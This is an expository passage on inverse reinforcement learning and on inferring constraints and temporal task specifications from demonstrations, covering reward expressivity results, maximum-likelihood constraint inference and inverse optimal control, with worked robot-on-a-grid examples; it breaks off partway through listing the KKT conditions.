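# Learning constraints and non-Markovian task specifications from demonstrations

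## Rewards, constraints and tasks that need memory

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical score, the reward, as it can. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from recordings of an expert doing a task well and infers a reward that would explain the behaviour. This reward is usually a number for each step, which suits some tasks badly. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a driver merging onto a highway. The gap the driver leaves depends on speed, traffic and weather, and it acts as a limit on the driver's behaviour rather than a reward. Other tasks depend on the order of events, as when a cook has to boil the water before adding the pasta. Newer methods therefore use the same recordings to infer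 what the expert avoids or which events must happen in which order.

### A robot, a key and a door

Take a robot on a floor of eight cells. It must fetch a key, then open a door, and never enter the wet cell.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | key | empty | start | wet | door |
| **B** | wall | wall | empty | empty | empty |

Stepping onto A1 picks up the key, and stepping onto A5 opens the door. The key is in a dead end, so the robot has to come back through its starting cell. An expert operator drives it in eight moves: left twice, right twice, down, right twice and up. Crossing A4 would have saved two moves.

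The standard model of such a task is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of states (here the eight cells), actions (up, down, left, right), the dynamics, which determine the state that follows from a given state and action, and a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s. A discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action and not on how the robot got there. A policy, written π, is a rule for choosing an action in each state, possibly at random. One run of a policy produces a trajectory τ, a sequence of states and actions, whose total reward is

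R(τ) = r(s₀, a₀) + γ·r(s₁, a₁) + γ²·r(s₂, a₂) + …

An optimal policy has the highest expected total reward. A demonstration is a recorded trajectory of an expert doing the task, such as the operator's eight moves.

### Many rewards for one behaviour

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out inverse reinforcement learning in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), where they characterised the set of all rewards under which a given policy is optimal. This set always contains the reward that is zero everywhere, because every policy is optimal under it, as *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out. If a robot always takes the shortest path to one cell, perhaps that cell has a high reward and the others have none, but doubling the reward gives the same behaviour, and so does adding a small penalty for every move. *Invariance in Policy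 Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) treats this ambiguity as a limit of the data, which more demonstrations of the same kind do not remove. The ambiguity can be harmful, because in every MDP larger than one state with two actions, some pair of rewards has the same optimal actions but ranks the other policies differently, as *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves.

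A method that has to output one reward needs some extra principle for choosing it. One option is to pick the reward that puts the widest gap between the expert and a policy that acts at random, which rules out zero; *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning* (2024) takes this route. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) adapts it to several imperfect demonstrators by comparing their average with a baseline policy that is clearly worse. The choice that matters most for learning constraints is older and probabilistic, and comes from Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their maximum-entropy model assumes that the expert follows a trajectory with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward:

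P(τ) = exp(R(τ)) / Z, where Z = the sum of exp(R(τ′)) over every possible trajectory τ′.

The partition function Z makes the probabilities add up to one. It is the hard part to compute, since the number of possible trajectories grows exponentially with their length. The model assumes that the expert usually does well but not always, which suits human demonstrators better than assuming perfection.

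Suppose that the robot already holds the key and stands on A3, that each move costs 1 (ignoring discounting), and that only two trajectories are possible: two moves across the wet cell, or four moves around it. Then Z = e⁻² + e⁻⁴ ≈ 0.154, so the short way has probability 0.88 and the detour 0.12. The probability that an expert takes the detour three times in a row is below 0.002. Removing the wet trajectory from Z raises the detour's probability to 1. The earliest methods for inferring constraints look for this kind of increase.

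The model also deals with the zero reward. That reward would make both ways equally likely, so it fits an expert who always goes round worse than a reward that favours going round. Some ambiguity remains, because adding the same amount to the reward of every trajectory multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor and leaves the probabilities unchanged. The formula also assumes that the dynamics are deterministic. Liu and colleagues explain that for random dynamics, researchers use a variant based on causal entropy, which measures only the randomness in the expert's choices, not in the world.

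### Limits on cost

A constrained MDP adds a cost function c(s, a), which assigns a penalty to state-action pairs, and a limit ε. The agent then has to

maximise E[ Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ] subject to E[ Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ ε,

where E stands for the average over the runs that the policy produces. The model suits any controller with several aims at once, such as high throughput with little delay, and Altman's textbook on the subject, published by Routledge, treats problems of that kind. In the robot's case c is 1 for entering A4 and 0 otherwise.

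With ε = 0, the constraint is hard, meaning no trajectory may break it, because costs are never negative and can average zero only if they are all zero. With ε above the lowest achievable cost, the constraint is soft, and single trajectories may exceed the limit as long as the average does not. For example, suppose the floor is slippery and a move out of B4 slides the robot up into the wet cell one time in twenty. Every route to the door then carries some risk, so a hard constraint forbids them all. A soft constraint with ε = 0.1 allows the detour, whose expected cost is about 0.05.

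Constraint inference means recovering unknown constraints from demonstrations. Most methods keep the problem manageable by assuming that the nominal reward, the one the expert pursues apart from the constraints, is known. This assumption reduces the ambiguity but does not eliminate it, because many different sets of forbidden cells in a grid world can explain the same detour.

### Why the robot's position is not enough

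The robot's current position is enough to tell whether it is breaking the wet-cell rule. But whether a robot on the door cell has completed "key, then door" depends on its earlier steps. A reward is Markovian if it depends only on the current state and action, while a task is non-Markovian if its success depends on the history of events.

No reward based only on position can ensure that the robot fetches the key and then goes to the door. If the reward for the key cell, A1, is large, the robot can step on and off it forever, and if it is small, the robot heads straight for the door. More generally, suppose some reward on position made the expert's eight moves optimal. The robot goes left on its first visit to A3 and down on its second. Both must be best actions on either visit, because a Markovian reward with no deadline gives the robot the same prospects each time. Going down on the first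 visit, and arriving without the key, is therefore exactly as good as doing the task properly.

Adding memory to the state, in this case a single bit for whether the robot has picked up the key, turns the task back into an ordinary MDP. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes reward machines as a way to keep just enough memory to do this, and *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (2026) notes that the reward is then Markovian in the pair of environment state and machine state.

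### Formal results on what rewards can express

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) showed that the problem extends well beyond key-and-door tasks. They considered three ways to define a task: a set of acceptable policies, a partial ranking of policies, or a partial ranking of trajectories. For each definition, they proved that there is a task in some environment that no Markovian reward can express. A reward expresses a set of acceptable policies if it makes all of them optimal and every other policy worse. One task that no Markovian reward can express is "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state is the robot's position.

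A smaller example, which *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) reuses, has two states and two actions. The agent must choose each action in exactly one state, so the acceptable policies are to take the first action in state one and the second in state two, or the reverse. Any reward that makes both policies optimal must make both actions optimal in both states, so taking the same action in both states is also optimal. The reasoning is the same as for cell A3. This task does not require memory, though, since each acceptable policy depends only on the current state. The reward fails because it scores each choice separately, while the task requires the choices in the two states to differ.

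These cases are not rare. For a given finite environment and task, a linear program can find a suitable reward, or show that none exists, in polynomial time. Abel and colleagues ran it on 200 randomly drawn sets of acceptable policies per setting, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly all settings, some sets had no suitable reward, and the share of such sets grew as the acceptable policies differed more from one another. They also proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them.

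Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, examined whether Markovian rewards can express constraints. They define a task as a ranking of all policies, which a reward expresses only if it reproduces the whole ranking. They proved that a single Markovian reward can express a task that combines several rewards only if the task is equivalent to maximising a weighted sum of them. A single Markovian reward therefore cannot express "maximise one reward provided that another reaches a threshold", except in degenerate cases such as a threshold that every policy meets.

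The robot holds the key, stands on A3, and may cross the wet cell, A4, on at most one run in ten. Four policies cross on 0%, 10%, 20% and 30% of runs. The first two respect the limit, so the quicker one, at 10%, is better. The last two break it, so the one that crosses less, at 20%, is better. No pair of scores for the wet route and the detour can produce this ranking. The average score changes linearly with the crossing rate, so crossing more often is always better, always worse or makes no difference. Memory does not help, because the scores already apply to whole trajectories. A hard constraint is easier to imitate, because a large enough penalty on A4 keeps the robot out if a dry route exists.

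Skalse and Abate add a class of tasks they call modal, which concern what the agent could do rather than what it does. Their example is "you should always be *able* to return to the start state". An ordinary reward can express this task in a particular environment if someone first works out which states there allow a return. Apart from trivial cases, no ordinary reward can express a modal task in every environment.

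How much these theorems matter depends on the definition of a task. If a task is just one policy that picks a fixed action in each state, a Markovian reward can always express it, as Skalse and Abate acknowledge. They reasonably prefer to define a task as a ranking of policies, because training in complicated environments rarely reaches the optimum and the reward must then also order imperfect policies correctly. The single-policy definition doesn't help with "key, then door", since no fixed action at A3 completes the task.

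Utility theory offers a way to test whether the inexpressible tasks are unreasonable, using von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms for preferences over gambles. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) restates a 2023 theorem by Bowling and colleagues that a Markovian reward can represent a preference over policies exactly when the preference satisfies those four axioms and a fifth, temporal γ-indifference. Roughly, the fifth requires that a step contribute the same worth whatever comes after it. "Key, then door" satisfies the first four because it amounts to scoring successful trajectories 1 and all others 0. It violates only the fifth, because picking up the key is worth everything if the door follows and nothing if it does not. That does not seem irrational. The soft constraint is harder to defend, since no way of scoring trajectories reproduces its ranking, so it conflicts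 with the original four axioms.

None of the richer alternatives covers everything either. In *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compared 17 ways of stating an objective, pair by pair. Reward machines can express whatever Markovian rewards can, and more. Linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for statements about sequences, can express some rankings that reward machines cannot, and vice versa. An LTL formula is either true or false of a trajectory, so when the dynamics are deterministic, it cannot strictly rank three deterministic policies. But LTL can sometimes distinguish policies more sharply. A robot that runs forever and has a tiny probability of entering the wet cell on each lap will eventually enter it, so its chance of satisfying "never enter the wet cell" is zero. Under a discounted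 reward, it scores almost the same as a robot that never enters. Subramani and colleagues conclude that reward learning, most of which assumes a Markovian reward, needs methods for other kinds of objective.

### Four kinds of output

Methods that infer something more structured than a reward produce four kinds of output. Two of them, reward machines and LTL formulas, are complete task specifications, meaning that they formally define which trajectories count as success. Both use propositions, which are yes-or-no facts about the current state such as "at the key", and a labelling function, which maps each state to the propositions true in it.

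| Output | What it consists of | For the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint | Forbidden states or actions, or a cost function with a limit | Never enter A4 |
| Subgoals | Intermediate states or conditions that parts of a demonstration aim at | Reach A1, then reach A5 |
| Reward machine | A finite-state machine that tracks progress and pays rewards on its transitions | "No key" → "key held" → "done", with a reward of 1 on the last transition and a dead end for entering A4 |
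| Temporal-logic formula | A statement in LTL about the whole trajectory | (¬door U key) ∧ F door ∧ G ¬wet |

In the formula, ¬ means "not", ∧ "and", U "until", F "eventually" and G "always". The formula requires the agent not to be at the door until it is at the key, to be at the door eventually, and always to stay off the wet cell. Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026), in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, give a longer formula for an office robot that must keep returning to the kitchen, visit the meeting room right after each kitchen visit, recharge now and then, stay within wifi range and never drive on the epoxy floor. An engineer can write such a formula by hand, or an algorithm can learn it from examples of good behaviour and sometimes bad behaviour.

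## Finding the most likely constraints in small, known environments

Forbidding the wet cell raised the probability of the robot's detour from 0.12 to 1. In *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Scobee and Sastry (2019) use this effect to search a list of possible constraints for the ones that make the demonstrations most probable. Their method needs a finite MDP with deterministic dynamics, a known nominal reward and demonstrations that never break the constraints.

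### The best constraint removes the most probability

Let C be a set of forbidden state-action pairs. An expert who respects C can follow only the trajectories that C allows, so the maximum-entropy model becomes

P(τ | C) = exp(R(τ)) / Z(C) if C allows τ, and 0 otherwise,

where Z(C) is the sum of exp(R(τ′)) over the allowed trajectories up to some maximum length. For N independent demonstrations the probabilities multiply:

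P(τ₁, …, τ_N | C) = exp(R(τ₁) + … + R(τ_N)) / Z(C)^N.

This holds as long as C allows all N demonstrations. If C forbids even one, the product is zero.

Scobee and Sastry assume that all candidate constraints are equally likely in advance. By Bayes' rule, the most probable constraint is the one that makes the demonstrations most likely. The numerator of this likelihood depends only on the reward and the demonstrations, which are fixed, so a constraint can change only the denominator, Z(C). The best constraint therefore has the smallest Z(C) among those that allow every demonstration.

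Let m(C) be the probability that an expert who is free to ignore C follows a trajectory that C forbids. Then Z(C) = Z · (1 − m(C)), so Z(C) is smallest when m(C) is largest. We therefore look for behavior that an unconstrained expert would very probably have shown but that no demonstration contains. For the robot standing on A3 with the key, the constraint against entering the wet cell has m = 0.88.

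The demonstrations affect the result only by ruling out candidate constraints. If experts entered a cell even once in a thousand runs, it is removed from the candidates, just as if they had entered it in every run.

### One state, action or feature at a time

Without further limits, this search gives a useless answer. Forbidding another state-action pair either shrinks Z(C) or leaves it unchanged, so no other set of constraints makes the demonstrations more likely than forbidding every pair they lack. On the robot's floor, that would ban turning back at B4 and stepping up from B3 to A3, just because the operator never did either.

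Scobee and Sastry consider several remedies. An engineer who knows the system can write a short library of plausible constraints. A penalty on the size of C would also work, but the search would have to compare every combination of candidates, and each new candidate doubles the number of combinations. They settle on minimal constraints, each of which forbids a single state, action or feature (a measurable property of a state-action pair, such as the distance it covers), and add them one at a time until the improvement becomes small.

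Scobee and Sastry give the example of a general car model that allows speeds up to 500 km/h and accelerations up to 12 m/s². For a specific car on a specific road, a speed limit may rule out all states above 100 km/h, and a weak engine may rule out all actions above 4 m/s². To compare such different constraints, they add a yes-or-no feature for every state and every action, so every candidate is a feature constraint with its own m.

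With deterministic dynamics, an expert who must avoid a state must also avoid every action that leads to it. If another state then has no allowed actions, the expert must avoid that state too. The method repeats this step until it finds no more states or actions to forbid.

### Computing the share of trajectories that touch a feature

The value of m for a candidate is the share of trajectories that touch its feature at least once. Ziebart and colleagues' maximum-entropy method has a backward pass, which computes the expert's policy π(a | s, t) at each time t, and a forward pass, which computes the expected number of visits. This number can't be used as m because it counts repeat visits. If half of all trajectories cross a cell twice and the other half never do, the expected number of visits is 1 but m is 0.5.

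Scobee and Sastry change the forward pass so that each trajectory counts once. For each time t and state s, it stores

- D(s, t), the probability that the expert is in s at time t, and
- Φᵢ(s, t), the probability that the expert is in s at time t and has already touched feature i.

At the start, D is the distribution of starting states and every Φᵢ is zero. Each time step then has two parts. The algorithm first finds the probability that has yet to touch the feature. For every action a that produces feature i in state s,

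Δᵢ(s, a) = D(s, t) − Φᵢ(s, t),

and for every other action Δᵢ is zero. It then moves both quantities along the dynamics, summing over all states s and actions a:

D(s′, t+1) = Σ D(s, t) · π(a | s, t) · P(s′ | s, a)

Φᵢ(s′, t+1) = Σ [Φᵢ(s, t) + Δᵢ(s, a)] · π(a | s, t) · P(s′ | s, a)

Summing Φᵢ(s, T) over all states at the final time T gives m for feature i. A single pass computes this value for every candidate.

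### The greedy loop and when it stops

One minimal constraint rarely explains everything, so an outer loop collects several:

1. Start with no constraints.
2. Run the backward and forward passes on the MDP with the constraints found so far.
3. Discard every candidate that some demonstration touches, and take the remaining one with the largest m.
4. Measure how much this candidate improves the fit. If the improvement is at most a chosen threshold, stop. Otherwise add the candidate and return to step 2.

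The measure of fit is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the demonstrations and the model,

D_KL(P_D ‖ P_C) = Σ P_D(τ) · ln( P_D(τ) / P_C(τ) ),

where P_D(τ) is the fraction of demonstrations that follow τ and P_C(τ) is the model's probability for τ under the current constraints. The divergence is zero when the two distributions match, and large when the model gives little probability to trajectories that experts often follow. Scobee and Sastry chose it over the probability of the whole set of demonstrations because that probability shrinks with every added demonstration, even one that repeats an earlier one.

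When a new constraint is added, the reward terms cancel and only the partition functions remain, so the improvement is −ln(1 − m), where m is the share of probability the new constraint removes, measured under the constraints already in place. A threshold of 0.1 therefore accepts any candidate that removes more than 9.5% of the remaining probability, while a threshold of 0.5 accepts only those that remove more than 39%.

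Picking the best candidate each time does not always give the best set. Suppose constraint A removes 0.40 of the probability, and constraints B and C remove 0.35 each without overlapping. B also covers half of what A removes, and C covers the other half. The greedy loop takes A first and then gains only 0.15 from either B or C, for a total of 0.55, while the best pair, B and C, removes 0.70.

This is the maximum coverage problem from computer science: choose a fixed number of sets so that together they cover as much as possible. Here the things to cover are trajectories, weighted by their probability, and each constraint covers the trajectories it forbids. Finding the best choice is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows an efficient algorithm for it in general. The greedy choice comes with a known guarantee, which Scobee and Sastry carry over to constraints. After i rounds, the probability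 removed is at least

1 − ((i − 1)/i)^i

times the most that any i candidates could remove. The factor is 1 for one constraint, 0.75 for two and 0.70 for three, and it never falls below 0.63. The guarantee concerns only the amount of probability removed. A set of constraints can come close to the optimum and still contain bans that do not exist.

### Three corridors

Suppose three corridors, with rewards of −2, −3 and −4, join two rooms. Ten demonstrators all take corridor 2, so the KL divergence is minus the logarithm of the model's probability for corridor 2.

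| Constraints so far | Corridor 1 | Corridor 2 | Corridor 3 | KL divergence | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 | 1.4076 | |
| Corridor 1 | 0 | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0.3133 | 1.0943 |
| Corridors 1 and 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.3133 |

The ban on corridor 1 is convincing, because an unconstrained expert would have used it two times out of three. The ban on corridor 3 is doubtful, because it is the worst of the three and the demonstrators may have avoided it for that reason alone. A threshold of 0.1 still bans corridor 3, while a threshold of 0.5 bans only corridor 1.

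The number of demonstrations doesn't affect this decision. If only corridor 1 were closed, a single demonstrator would skip corridor 3 with probability 0.73, so one skip is hardly evidence that corridor 3 is closed too. Ten demonstrators would all skip it with probability 0.04, so ten skips are fairly strong evidence. The gain is 0.3133 in both cases, so the stopping rule gives the same result. More demonstrations do help if corridor 3 is really open, because someone will eventually use it, which removes it from the list of candidates.

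Now suppose that one of the ten takes corridor 1, perhaps by mistake. Corridor 1 is then no longer a candidate, which leaves only corridor 3, with m = 0.090 and a gain of 0.094. This gain is below even the threshold of 0.1, so the algorithm returns no constraints. Yet the probability that an unconstrained group of ten would use corridor 1 at most once is only about 0.0004. Scobee and Sastry describe this sensitivity to a single violation as a limitation of their method, and later methods for soft constraints address it.

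### Tests on a grid and with people

Scobee and Sastry first tested the method on a 9-by-9 grid. The agent moves from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right, in any of eight directions, and its reward is the negative of the distance travelled. The true environment contains forbidden states, actions and features. With 100 demonstrations and a threshold of 0.1, the algorithm selected a feature, an action and states that were all truly forbidden. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. Few agents heading for the bottom-right corner would make that move even if it were allowed, so the demonstrations would rarely include it with or without the ban.

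They then varied the threshold and the number of demonstrations, averaging ten random draws for each setting. Lowering the threshold increased the share of inferred constraints that were false, and adding demonstrations reduced it. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the model overfitted, matching the demonstrations closely but producing many false constraints. The threshold of 0.1 gave the best balance. This was a favourable test, because the demonstrations came from the same maximum-entropy model that the algorithm assumes.

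In a second test, sixteen volunteers walked across a room around an obstacle on the floor, and Scobee and Sastry mapped their paths onto cells one foot square. They learned the nominal reward with ordinary inverse reinforcement learning from walks through the same space without the obstacle, so they did not have to guess it. The algorithm found an obstacle in the middle of the room. It marked only some of the obstacle's cells, but those made the others unlikely to be visited. It also marked three cells that were free. A lower threshold would have marked the rest of the obstacle, but probably more free cells too.

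### Constraints that are too strict

The three false cells reflect a general bias. Enlarging a constraint never lowers the likelihood if no demonstration touches the added part, so the preference for minimal constraints has to come from the list of candidates and the threshold. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses four 7-by-7 maps to measure how well methods recover the least restrictive constraint that explains the expert's behaviour.

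Wrongly banning a cell does little harm while the robot repeats the expert's task, since the expert completed it without entering that cell. It does more harm when the robot gets a new goal and the banned cell lies on the best route, or the only one.

The greedy search and its threshold are still in use, and they still produce false bans. In *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026) applied them to demonstrators with different preferences on small grids where water tiles are off limits. Their algorithm found most of the water but also banned dry tiles that no demonstrator had happened to cross. Over 50 sets of demonstrations at a threshold of 0.05, it found on average 95.5% of the forbidden tiles, and 87% of the tiles it marked were forbidden. With 20 demonstrations, the rate of false bans rose slightly when they enlarged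 the grid from 5-by-5 to 10-by-10, because the demonstrations covered a smaller part of it.

Of four thresholds between 0.01 and 2, the highest gave the fewest false constraints, but this is only weak evidence in its favor. With a single type of demonstrator, a threshold of 2 accepts only constraints that remove at least 86% of the remaining probability, and few real constraints do that. Shah and colleagues also describe the opposite error, in which a low threshold leads the algorithm to declare a tile impassable when the demonstrators merely disliked it. A wrong nominal reward has the same effect, since the algorithm can mistake any preference missing from the reward for a constraint.

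Even a perfect search cannot always distinguish a forbidden state from the states that lead to it. If a car is moving towards a wall so fast that no braking or steering can save it, every trajectory through its current state hits the wall. Forbidding both that state and the wall therefore allows exactly the same trajectories as forbidding the wall alone, and the two constraints have the same likelihood. Control engineers call the set of all states from which failure is unavoidable, including the failures themselves, a backward reachable tube. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) shows that constraint inference recovers this tube rather than only the set of failures. The tube depends on the dynamics of the vehicle that supplied the demonstrations, so the learned constraint would be stricter than necessary for a car with better brakes.

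### Continuous states

Scobee and Sastry's forward pass visits every state, so it cannot run directly on a system with infinitely many states, such as a pendulum or a car. In *Discretizing Dynamics for Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference*, Stocking, McPherson and colleagues (2021) approximated such systems with a grid. For every cell and control input, they simulated the real dynamics from the centre of the cell for a fixed time and recorded where the system ended up and which candidate regions it crossed on the way. Without the record of crossed regions, the model could jump over a forbidden region between two time steps. They recommend candidate regions of equal size, because a larger region removes more trajectories and tends to be selected for that reason alone.

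A grid with ten cells per dimension needs 100 cells for a pendulum, whose state is an angle and a speed, and 10,000 for a car model with four dimensions. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference on Continuous State Spaces* (Stocking, McPherson and colleagues, 2022) avoids this growth by sampling. It uses the relation Z(C)/Z = 1 − m(C), derived above, where the ratio is the probability that an unconstrained expert happens to respect C. One can estimate this probability by generating many unconstrained trajectories and calculating the fraction that stay clear of the region.

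Generating them requires a policy that behaves like the maximum-entropy expert. Stocking and colleagues trained a neural network with reinforcement learning to maximise

E[ R(τ) − (1/β) · ln π(τ) ],

where π(τ) is the probability that the policy gives to the trajectory and β measures how closely the expert pursues the reward. The second term rewards variety, so that the policy tries several routes in proportion to their merit. The usual way to represent continuous actions, a bell curve around one preferred action, would commit the policy to a single route. They therefore let the network choose among a few fixed actions. Accuracy then depends on the number of samples: with 10,000 of them, the chance that an estimated share is off by more than 0.02 is below 0.001.

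Sampling works poorly when the expert is nearly perfect, because with a large β almost all samples follow the best route and hardly any resemble what the expert does when a constraint blocks it. Stocking and colleagues instead sample from a less careful expert with a smaller value βₛ. They correct for the difference by averaging exp((β − βₛ) · R(τ)) over the samples that respect the constraint and multiplying the result by the share of samples that do. The constraint with the smallest product is the most likely.

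The program can rank the regions before it sees any demonstration, because the ranking depends only on the reward and the dynamics. When a demonstration arrives, the program removes the regions that the demonstration entered and returns the highest-ranked remaining region. This is fast enough for a robot that has to react while it watches someone else swerve.

In simulation, Stocking and colleagues divided the pendulum's states into 100 candidate regions and forbade one. After only a few demonstrations, the method ranked the forbidden region among the most likely constraints. It did about as well as the grid approximation when the region lay near the pendulum's resting position, and better when it lay where the motion is unstable and small approximation errors grow.

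In another test, a person drove a one-tenth-scale car by remote control along a track with an obstacle in the right lane. The method had to locate the obstacle from a single run, choosing among 28 candidate regions, 14 in each lane. In three of the seven runs it chose the region that best matched the obstacle. In the other four it chose the region next to that one, because the driver had turned slightly earlier than necessary. The method treats a driver's safety margin as part of the constraint, which is another way the result can be too strict.

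Someone still has to supply the list of candidate regions, and the method cannot infer a constraint that is missing from it. Training a neural network to separate allowed from forbidden states removes the need for a list, but the learned constraint is harder to inspect. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (2021) extends Scobee and Sastry's method to random dynamics.

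### From lists of cells to rules

A long list of forbidden state-action pairs is hard to check, even if each entry is clear. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Through Logic Constraint Inference* (Baert, Leroux and Simoens, 2023) turns the list into general rules. One rule such as "do not drive off the road" can replace hundreds of entries. Each round first follows Scobee and Sastry's method and forbids the state-action pair that an unconstrained agent would visit most, among those that appear in no demonstration. Inductive logic programming is then used to find logical rules that permit everything in the demonstrations and exclude the inferred pairs. Any other pairs that the rules exclude are also forbidden before the next round.

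In the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs, the method learned the single rule that a larger disk must not lie on a smaller one. At a simulated junction with traffic lights, it learned thirteen rules, nine that keep cars on the road and four that make them stop at a red light.

Baert's doctoral thesis, *Learning Symbolic Representations from Demonstration for Interpretable Agent Behavior* (2025), which reprints this work, tests the rules on a new agent learning to cross the junction. Without constraints, the agent broke a traffic rule with probability 0.32 during training and 0.036 afterwards. With the same number of rounds but only the list of inferred pairs, these probabilities were 0.25 and 0.011. With the logical rules, both were zero. Because the agent could not choose actions that the rules forbid, the zeros mean that the rules covered every real traffic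 violation it might have committed.

Generalising also spreads mistakes. Baert notes that if the light happens to be green in every demonstration, the method may learn a rule that a car must never stand in front of a red light. With few demonstrations, the rules therefore forbid large areas that are allowed, but adding demonstrations reduces the number of these errors. An engineer can spot and delete a strange rule much more easily than a wrong entry in a list of several hundred pairs.

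This approach requires someone to write the background knowledge, define the kinds of rules to consider and translate states into logical facts. The calculation still runs over all states and actions, and searching for rules took most of the running time at the junction. With that time included, the agent with rules was no faster than one that learned from scratch. In a workshop paper of the same year, Baert, Leroux and Simoens (2023) note that lists of states and logical rules are readable but confined to small problems, while methods that scale to complex problems are much less readable.

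## Reading constraints from optimal trajectories in robot control

The maximum-entropy model treats the expert as usually good but somewhat random. Control engineers often know the robot's equations of motion and the objective it should minimise, such as path length or time, and they assume the demonstration is optimal or close to it. Inverse optimal control works backwards from such a trajectory. It often recovers the objective from known constraints, as *Inverse Optimal Control with Constraint Relaxation* (2025) does, but the same reasoning can recover a constraint from a known objective. The objective here is the nominal reward with its sign reversed, which is separate from the cost function of a constrained MDP.

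### Every cheaper trajectory must break a rule

*Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) starts from the argument that if a trajectory scores better on the objective than an optimal demonstration and respects the dynamics, the control limits, the start and the goal, it must break an unstated constraint. On the robot's floor, the operator took four moves from A3 to the door after fetching the key, although the route through A4 takes only two. The shorter route visits A3, A4 and A5. The operator stood on A3 and A5, so A4 must be forbidden.

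This argument avoids the doubtful ban in the three-corridor example. The demonstrators took the corridor worth −3, so the one worth −2 must be closed. They would have avoided the one worth −4 even if it were open, because it is worse than the one they took.

For a real robot, Chou and colleagues divide the space into cells and give each cell z a variable O(z), which is 1 if the cell is forbidden and 0 if it is allowed. An integer program, an optimisation problem with whole-number variables, looks for values such that

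- Σ O(z) = 0 over the cells of each demonstration, and
- Σ O(z) ≥ 1 over the cells of each cheaper trajectory.

There are usually far too many trajectories that outperform the demonstration to list, so the method samples them by hit-and-run. It treats a whole trajectory as one point in a high-dimensional space, moves a random distance in a random direction without leaving the set of better trajectories, and repeats. A long trajectory is weak evidence because any of its cells could be the forbidden one. The method therefore also varies a short piece of a demonstration while holding the rest fixed. If moving a single point along the demonstration improves the trajectory, that point's new position is forbidden.

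People rarely drive optimally. If a demonstration's cost may exceed the optimum by up to a fraction δ, only trajectories with a cost below the demonstration's cost divided by 1 + δ are certainly unsafe. For people steering a simulated car, Chou and colleagues treated any trajectory with less than 90% of the demonstration's cost as unsafe. They let the probability of being unsafe fall from 1 to 0 as the cost rose from 90% to 100%.

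### A guaranteed subset, and what stays unknown

Many unsafe sets can satisfy the integer program, so finding one proves little. The method therefore reruns the program with each cell in turn forced to be safe. If the program then has no solution, that cell belongs to every unsafe set that fits the data.

With optimal demonstrations, the cells found this way all lie inside the true forbidden region if no grid cell straddles its edge and every trajectory has a recorded point in each cell it crosses. If the recording skips cells, the method can also mark allowed cells as forbidden. The error is at most the distance the system can travel during the longest sampled piece of trajectory. That distance can be large, since these pieces lasted up to 14.1 seconds for one simulated car.

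In a test on a 5-by-5 grid, there are 2²⁵, or about 34 million, possible unsafe sets. Four demonstrations around a U-shaped obstacle narrow these to 256 if the only evidence is that visited cells are allowed. Adding the lower-cost trajectories as evidence narrows them to three. More demonstrations cannot distinguish these three, because no task has a lower-cost trajectory that crosses just one of the two cells that remain uncertain.

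The same deadlock can occur on the robot's floor. Suppose the wet patch covers A4 and A5, the door is at A6, and the row below is dry. If an optimal demonstration takes the detour through the dry row instead of the shorter straight path, at least one of the two cells must be wet. But a path through only one of them is never shorter than a dry path, whatever the start and goal, so optimal demonstrations can't show whether A4, A5 or both are wet.

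The method also cannot prove that states deep inside a forbidden region are forbidden. It can prove that a state is forbidden only if every other state on the lower-cost trajectory is known to be safe, so the robot must be able to step into the state from a safe place and out again. If the robot moves at most Δx per time step, the state must lie within Δx of the region's edge, and in continuous time it must lie on the edge itself. The middle of a wide pillar therefore stays unproven however many people walk around it. This would matter little if the method found the whole outer layer, since a robot with the same step length cannot reach the middle without landing in that layer first. But the layer often has gaps, for example along a long straight wall, where no shorter path has just one point inside the wall.

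Here too, a grid becomes too large in high dimensions. *Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2019) replaces the grid with shapes described by a few unknown numbers, such as boxes, and needs only a simulator instead of the equations of motion. Assuming a shape also lets the method infer that points between known forbidden points are forbidden, because a box that contains two points contains everything on the line between them. This extrapolation weakens the guarantee. If the true region needs more boxes than the program uses, some of the points it marks as forbidden may be allowed.

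### The KKT conditions

Sampling cheaper trajectories is slow and unreliable for robots with many joints or complicated dynamics. The Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions make it unnecessary. Apart from degenerate cases, they hold at every local optimum, meaning a solution that no small change can improve. For a price J(x) to minimise subject to g(x) ≤ 0, they are:

1. g(x) ≤ 0. The solution obeys the constraint.
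2. λ ≥ 0. The number λ, called a multiplier, measures how hard the constraint holds the solution back.
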